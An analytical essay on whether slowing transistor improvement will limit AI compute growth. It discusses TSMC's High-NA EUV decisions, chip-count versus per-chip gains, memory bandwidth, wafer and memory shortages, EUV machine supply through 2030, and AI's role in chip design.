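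This partly supports Jon Y's case and partly weakens it. Customers do pay more for each transistor, and he says TSMC's profit on one node pays for the next. But a company that can charge twice its production cost is not close to the point where the next node becomes unaffordable. The high price of N2 is better evidence that TSMC has little competition than that scaling is becoming too expensive to continue.

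### The $400 million machine

High-NA EUV is the clearest recent case of a chipmaker turning down a technology because of its price. The machines can print 8-nanometre features in a single exposure, compared with 13 nanometres for today's EUV machines. Without High-NA, a fab must print its finest layers in two or more passes, each with its own extra steps. A High-NA machine costs about twice as much as a current EUV machine, so it must replace much of that extra work to pay for itself. With current mask sizes, it also exposes half as much of the wafer at a time, so the largest AI chips would need two exposures joined together.

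In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, told reporters that the company had no current plans to adopt High-NA EUV machines, which sell for more than €350 million (about $410 million). The Edge Singapore reported that TSMC would hold off through 2029 to save money. *Why is TSMC not in a rush to adopt high-NA EUV?* (van Gerven, 2026) notes that two newly announced nodes, A13 and A12, would use ordinary EUV. At the annual meeting in June, a shareholder asked whether TSMC was overconfident and might repeat Intel's mistakes. C.C. Wei, the chairman, replied that TSMC had bought High-NA equipment but was not yet using it in production because of the cost, according to CNA's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026).

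Then in September TSMC announced that it plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* reports that TSMC will start with ordinary masks and aims to introduce masks twice the size, which remove the half-exposure problem, by 2033. So the reports that TSMC was delaying High-NA because of cost were right.

Samsung has also been cautious. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* that the company is moving more slowly than Intel because it needs to make its contract manufacturing profitable again, and that the debate at Samsung is less about yield than about financial returns. Samsung has also moved its 1.4-nanometre node to 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*.

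Samsung's situation looks like the one Jon Y describes, in which a manufacturer without enough profitable orders starts to fall behind. TSMC's does not, because a company running out of money would delay its new nodes. TSMC delayed only the machine and still plans A14 for 2028 and A13 and A12 for 2029. Its engineers had found a cheaper way to keep scaling, and a simple extrapolation of rising costs leaves out that kind of response.

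### Fifty years of the same warning

People have expected cost to end Moore's law almost since it was proposed. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, the investor who helped finance Intel, holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. The Fab's *Running Faster?* recounts a joke from Intel's boardroom in 1975 that Rock's law would eventually kill Moore's. At that rate, the cost multiplies nearly 6,000 times in half a century, yet the industry kept finding the money. In 2017 Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, estimated that its 3-nanometre fab would cost upwards of $15 billion, according to *Running Faster?*. TSMC built it and went on to N2. The price of High-NA also follows precedent. According to TechInsights, each new generation of lithography since the 1980s has cost about twice as much as the last.

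Earlier warnings that cost would end scaling failed because the market kept growing, as sales of personal computers paid for one era's fabs and sales of smartphones paid for the next. That record is a reason to be cautious about predicting the last node, and Jon Y doesn't predict one. It is weaker evidence that funding will always be available, since each new era needed a bigger market than the one before. The warnings were also half right, because most of the companies that used to scale transistors gave up even though scaling continued.

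The better objection is that buyers of AI chips care much more about what a chip earns than what its transistors cost. On Bajarin's estimates, the silicon for a chip with 100 billion transistors costs $540 at N5 and $1,100 at A16. The extra $560 is less than 2 per cent of the price of an accelerator that sells for $30,000. If the new chip does even 5 per cent more work for the same electricity, a buyer who is short of power will gladly pay the difference. Bajarin says such buyers now judge hardware by its output per watt and per dollar of the whole system. He also thinks that without AI, rising transistor costs would have limited the leading edge much more severely, so he and Dylan Patel agree that AI rescued it.

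Phones benefit less, because nobody earns more from a phone whose processor is 15 per cent faster. But Shilov (2026), in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, reports that phone makers and AI customers both plan to use A14. Apple has not yet said it will stop moving to newer processes.

Jon Y has doubted that AI can fund scaling for long. He told Asian Century Stocks that the boom in demand for GPUs was unsustainable unless ordinary people adopted AI widely. "You can't build roads forever," he said. "Eventually people have to drive on them." Many people have since adopted it, and by June 2026 ChatGPT's mobile app had more than a billion monthly users, according to CNA. His worry about revenue is harder to dismiss, because a manufacturer must commit money long before it knows what customers will pay. Wei said in July that developing a node such as A14,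 building the capacity and reaching mass production now takes five to seven years, as TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) reports. On that schedule, TSMC is already deciding how much to spend on chips it will sell in the early 2030s.

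## How fast AI compute can grow if transistors improve slowly

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's H100, it grew about sixfold.

Transistors improve far more slowly. N2 uses up to 30 per cent less power than the node before it, so a chip can do up to 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much work per joule. If a node like that arrives every three years, work per joule rises by the cube root of 1.43, or about 13 per cent a year. That is a factor of 3.3 over a decade, while growth of 2.5 times a year is a factor of more than 9,000, so nearly all of the growth must come from other sources.

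### More chips and better chips

The simplest way to split the growth is:

compute sold = number of chips × performance per chip

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts the growth in performance per chip at about 1.6 times a year since 2015. Dividing 2.5 by 1.6 leaves another 1.6 for the number of chips, so the two contribute about equally. The same division works for electricity and money:

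| Unit | Performance per unit, growth per year | Units bought, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Watt | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 1.8 to 1.9 times |
| Dollar | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |

The split is rough because the figures cover different periods. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Estimates of the growth in performance per watt vary. Epoch's overview gives 40 per cent a year but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which works out at 29 per cent a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34 per cent a year for the leading machines.

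If new nodes stopped arriving tomorrow and everything else carried on, losing their 13 per cent a year would cut compute growth from 2.5 to 2.2 times a year, and compute would double about every ten months instead of every nine. The effect would be much larger for a data centre that can't get more power. Its compute grows only 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, as the middle column shows, and new nodes account for between a third and a half of that growth.

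### Gains without smaller transistors

Nvidia's own history shows how much designers can add. In 2023 Bill Dally, its chief scientist, told the Hot Chips conference that one of its GPUs ran neural networks about a thousand times faster than a GPU of ten years earlier. He split the gain into four factors:

16 (shorter numbers) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2 (sparsity) × 2.5 (manufacturing) = 1,000

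A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies, so going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about sixteen times smaller. A complex instruction starts a whole block of multiplications at once, which saves the energy of fetching and decoding an instruction for each. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The move from 28 to 5 nanometres, which took TSMC nine years, accounts for a factor of 2.5 in the overall improvement, and design accounts for the remaining factor of 400.

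Designers can't repeat the largest of those gains. Epoch's overview says that common number formats are already down to 8 or 4 bits, with little or no room to shrink further.

Even so, the next generation improved a good deal. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the same process node as the Hopper generation before them, which includes the H100. Epoch's sales figures show that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell dominated. That was 56 per cent more than a year earlier, and it bought 2.8 times the performance, so a dollar went about 80 per cent further without a new node. Epoch's measure also gives no credit for shorter numbers. (Part of the gain is simply more silicon, since each Blackwell GPU joins two large chips.)

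In practice the difference can be even larger. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel estimates that Blackwell has about a 20-fold advantage over the earlier generation when running large Chinese models at 100 tokens, or word fragments, a second, though its raw arithmetic is only two or three times faster. Much of the difference comes from networking, as Nvidia now links 72 GPUs at full speed instead of eight. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a similar pattern for the whole industry, with the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

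### The cost of moving data

Jon Y said on Hear This Idea in 2023 that memory was the main bottleneck for AI and that he didn't see many others. The arithmetic in a neural network is simple, but the chip has to fetch the numbers first. His interviewers cited a claim from one of his videos that fetching data from another chip takes about 200 times as much energy as the calculation itself. They also recalled that electrical connections take about 80 per cent of the energy in Google's TPUs.

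Ideally, the whole model would be kept in SRAM, next to the arithmetic units. Jon Y imagined a chip with half a wafer of memory and called the idea "absolutely ridiculous" because it would cost too much. New nodes have done little to help. SRAM did not shrink between N5 and N3, so a chip that was half SRAM and half logic by area would have shrunk by only 12 per cent.

Chip designers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary memory (DRAM) stacked several layers high and placed right beside the processor. According to Patel, one stack of the latest version has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of some 2.5 terabytes a second. Conventional memory on the same stretch of the chip's edge might have 64 lines and carry 64 gigabytes a second, about a fortieth as much. If a chip has to read 25 gigabytes of a model's weights for each token,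 it can do so about 100 times a second with one HBM stack and between two and three times a second with conventional memory.

Shrinking the transistor makes it harder in one respect to supply the multipliers with data, because doubling the density puts twice as many in the same area while the chip's edge, where data comes in, stays the same length. Advanced packaging helps by joining several chips so closely that data crosses between them almost as if they were one. Patel estimates that data moves at roughly tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread one model over 160 GPUs, so its data had to cross these boundaries constantly.

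In the joint conversation of October 2024, Dylan Patel said that better architecture could bring gains of 100 times "even if we literally stopped shrinking", because most of the power in an H100 goes into moving data. Asked how long this would take, he gave no date. If designers removed all data movement, the 80 per cent figure implies that a chip would become five times as efficient. To reach 100, they would also have to make the arithmetic twenty times as efficient, and they have already made the easy savings from using shorter numbers. Gains of several times look well supported, but a gain of 100 times is speculative.

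Patel also thinks that AI badly needs new nodes. He estimates that the step from 5 to 3 nanometres cuts power per transistor by only about 20 per cent, but that the whole system saves more because a denser chip keeps more of the work on the chip. He is right in principle, so the 13 per cent a year above is probably too low. But the stall in SRAM scaling weakens his argument. When a chip multiplies large matrices, its traffic to outside memory is inversely proportional to the square root of its on-chip memory, so 15 per cent more SRAM would cut that traffic by only about 7 per cent.

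In 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether old 7-nanometre factories could make up for a shortage of new chips. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the much newer B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion, about three times as many. Dylan Patel replied that the gap would be much wider in practice, because a model spread over more and weaker chips loses time whenever data moves between them. He still thought buyers might go back to 7-nanometre chips if they became desperate enough.

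### Taking wafers from phones

In 2023, Jon Y said the first priority was to let TSMC make more hardware, and the second was to improve it. He said that high-performance computing brought in about 7 per cent of TSMC's revenue and Apple about 20 per cent. TSMC's own high-performance computing category was several times larger because it includes ordinary processors. His figure was close if he meant only AI processors for servers, which TSMC told investors that summer made up about 6 per cent of revenue.

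His interviewers took this to mean that TSMC could "easily" make ten times as many AI chips by switching customers. That was too generous, since giving AI all of Apple's share would have multiplied AI's share by about four. Jon Y also expected talk of a GPU shortage to die down once TSMC had time to respond. TSMC did make far more AI chips, but demand grew faster.

By early 2026, Patel said, Nvidia had become TSMC's largest customer, and there was no more capacity to take from phones and PCs. Apple used the vast majority of N3 in 2025. Dwarkesh Patel, citing SemiAnalysis, put Nvidia's share of N3 at around 70 per cent by 2027. If Nvidia took every remaining wafer, its N3 supply would grow by 43 per cent, which is less than one year's growth in the number of AI chips. Some of those wafers already go to AI chips from Google and Amazon.

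N2 has more room, since Apple has most of its capacity in 2026 and Patel forecasts that Apple will have about half in 2027. He doubts that TSMC would force Apple out. Any shift would also take more than a year, because a chip designed for one node can't simply move to another.

Jon Y's own test was whether an AI company would become the exclusive launch customer for a new node, and within three years something close to that has happened. AMD is bringing out a processor and part of an AI chip on N2 at about the same time as Apple's first N2 chips, which Patel calls a big risk for AMD. For A16, he says the first customer is an AI company, not Apple. TSMC doesn't publish who buys which node, so this rests on Patel's word, and he doesn't say that the A16 customer is exclusive.

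### What ran short in 2026

According to Patel, Google asked TSMC for more N3 wafers in late 2025, after demand for its Gemini models jumped, but TSMC could offer only perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026. A new fab takes two to three years to build.

Memory was even scarcer, and it now makes up most of the capacity that phones are still losing to AI. Manufacturers lost money on memory in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and Patel expects no meaningful new ones until late 2027 or 2028. HBM also stores only a quarter to a third as much per wafer as conventional memory, so each gigabyte for AI displaces three or four gigabytes for phones and laptops. The price of phone memory roughly tripled, which Patel estimates adds about $100 to the cost of an iPhone. He expected phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026.

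Patel worries less about electricity, which he considers the previous year's bottleneck. Data centres that can't get ordinary gas turbines can run on ship engines, fuel cells or converted aircraft engines. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from about $1.40 an hour to $1.50, which hardly matters to a buyer short of chips. He does expect a shortage of electricians.

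From about 2028 he expects the limit to be EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. His estimate runs as follows:

1. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
2. Together these need about 2 million EUV exposures.
3. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time manages about 590,000 a year, so a gigawatt a year occupies roughly three and a half machines.
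4. ASML makes about 70 machines a year and may reach 100 by 2030. The world would then have about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

The industry now adds 20 to 30 gigawatts a year. Reaching 200 by 2030 would mean growth of 1.6 to 1.8 times a year, and with the gains in performance per watt, compute would grow 2.1 to 2.5 times a year. AI could therefore just about keep up its present pace until 2030 by taking every EUV machine in the world. With half of them, growth would be 1.8 to 2.1 times a year. After that, 100 new machines a year would add only 14 per cent to the total, about as much as the 13 per cent a year from new nodes. Slow transistor improvement matters little while the number of chips is growing by more than half each year. It would matter a great deal then. (Patel leaves out improvements in the machines themselves, so the real ceiling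 is somewhat higher.)

### Whether the money keeps coming

Jon Y said all this depends on someone continuing to pay for it, and so far companies have. Patel put the combined capital spending of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at about $600 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. If it quadruples every three years, $600 billion becomes $3.8 trillion in 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the world's largest AI supercomputer would cost $200 billion that year, compared with $7 billion in March 2025.

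Funding for AI compute has already faltered once. Patel recalls that in the second half of 2025, investors doubted OpenAI could pay for all the computing it had ordered. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply it with data centres, fell sharply, lenders grew nervous, and for about four months suppliers would not sign new deals with OpenAI. They resumed once it had raised $110 billion. Even the richest buyers have less money to spare than before. Patel says Google wants to make $300 billion of capital investments in 2027 and reduce its free cash flow, the money left over after such spending, to zero.

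Customers' behaviour is more reassuring. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In 2024 an H100 rented for about $2.15 an hour or less on a six-month contract. By early 2026 Patel had seen AI companies sign two- or three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, even though much better chips were on sale. If the industry had built too much, rents on older chips would be falling. But lenders can lose confidence before demand falls, and either would reduce chip orders.

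### AI that helps to make chips

When asked about artificial general intelligence in 2023, Jon Y said he didn't spend time on it, didn't know what the term meant and thought its definition kept changing. He said people at TSMC cared about getting that year's chip done. The company had said on an earnings call that it didn't know whether AI revenue would last, as it had once said about revenue from Bitcoin miners.

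That caution helps explain the shortages. Patel says the AI companies know how much they need, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and some firms further down the supply chain build half. TSMC still prefers to give wafers to ordinary server processors, which it considers steadier business.

In his Hear This Idea interview, Jon Y also discussed whether AI might speed up its own growth by improving chips. He said that computers already did much of the circuit layout and that AI would do more of it. One interviewer suggested that this might make chips 1 to 5 per cent cheaper, which would be useful but not explosive. Jon Y agreed, comparing it to meeting your targets for the year and getting a "$5 bonus". At today's rate, a single gain of 5 per cent equals about three weeks of growth in AI compute.

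In 2024, Dylan Patel hoped for a much larger gain, a hundredfold, which would be equal to about five years of growth. A modern chip has so many possible layouts that engineers have examined almost none of them, and he wondered what would happen if AI let them run experiments a thousand times faster. The improvements he could point to at the time ranged from a few per cent to a little over ten per cent, nearly all in design rather than manufacturing.

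AI has since become far better at work that people do entirely on a computer, and chip design is mostly that kind of work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Jon Y's "$5 bonus" therefore looks too low for design. It may stay accurate for longer in the fab, where experiments require processing real wafers. Companies keep their recipes secret, and Patel says engineers pass much of their knowledge to one another without writing it down, so AI models have little to learn from.
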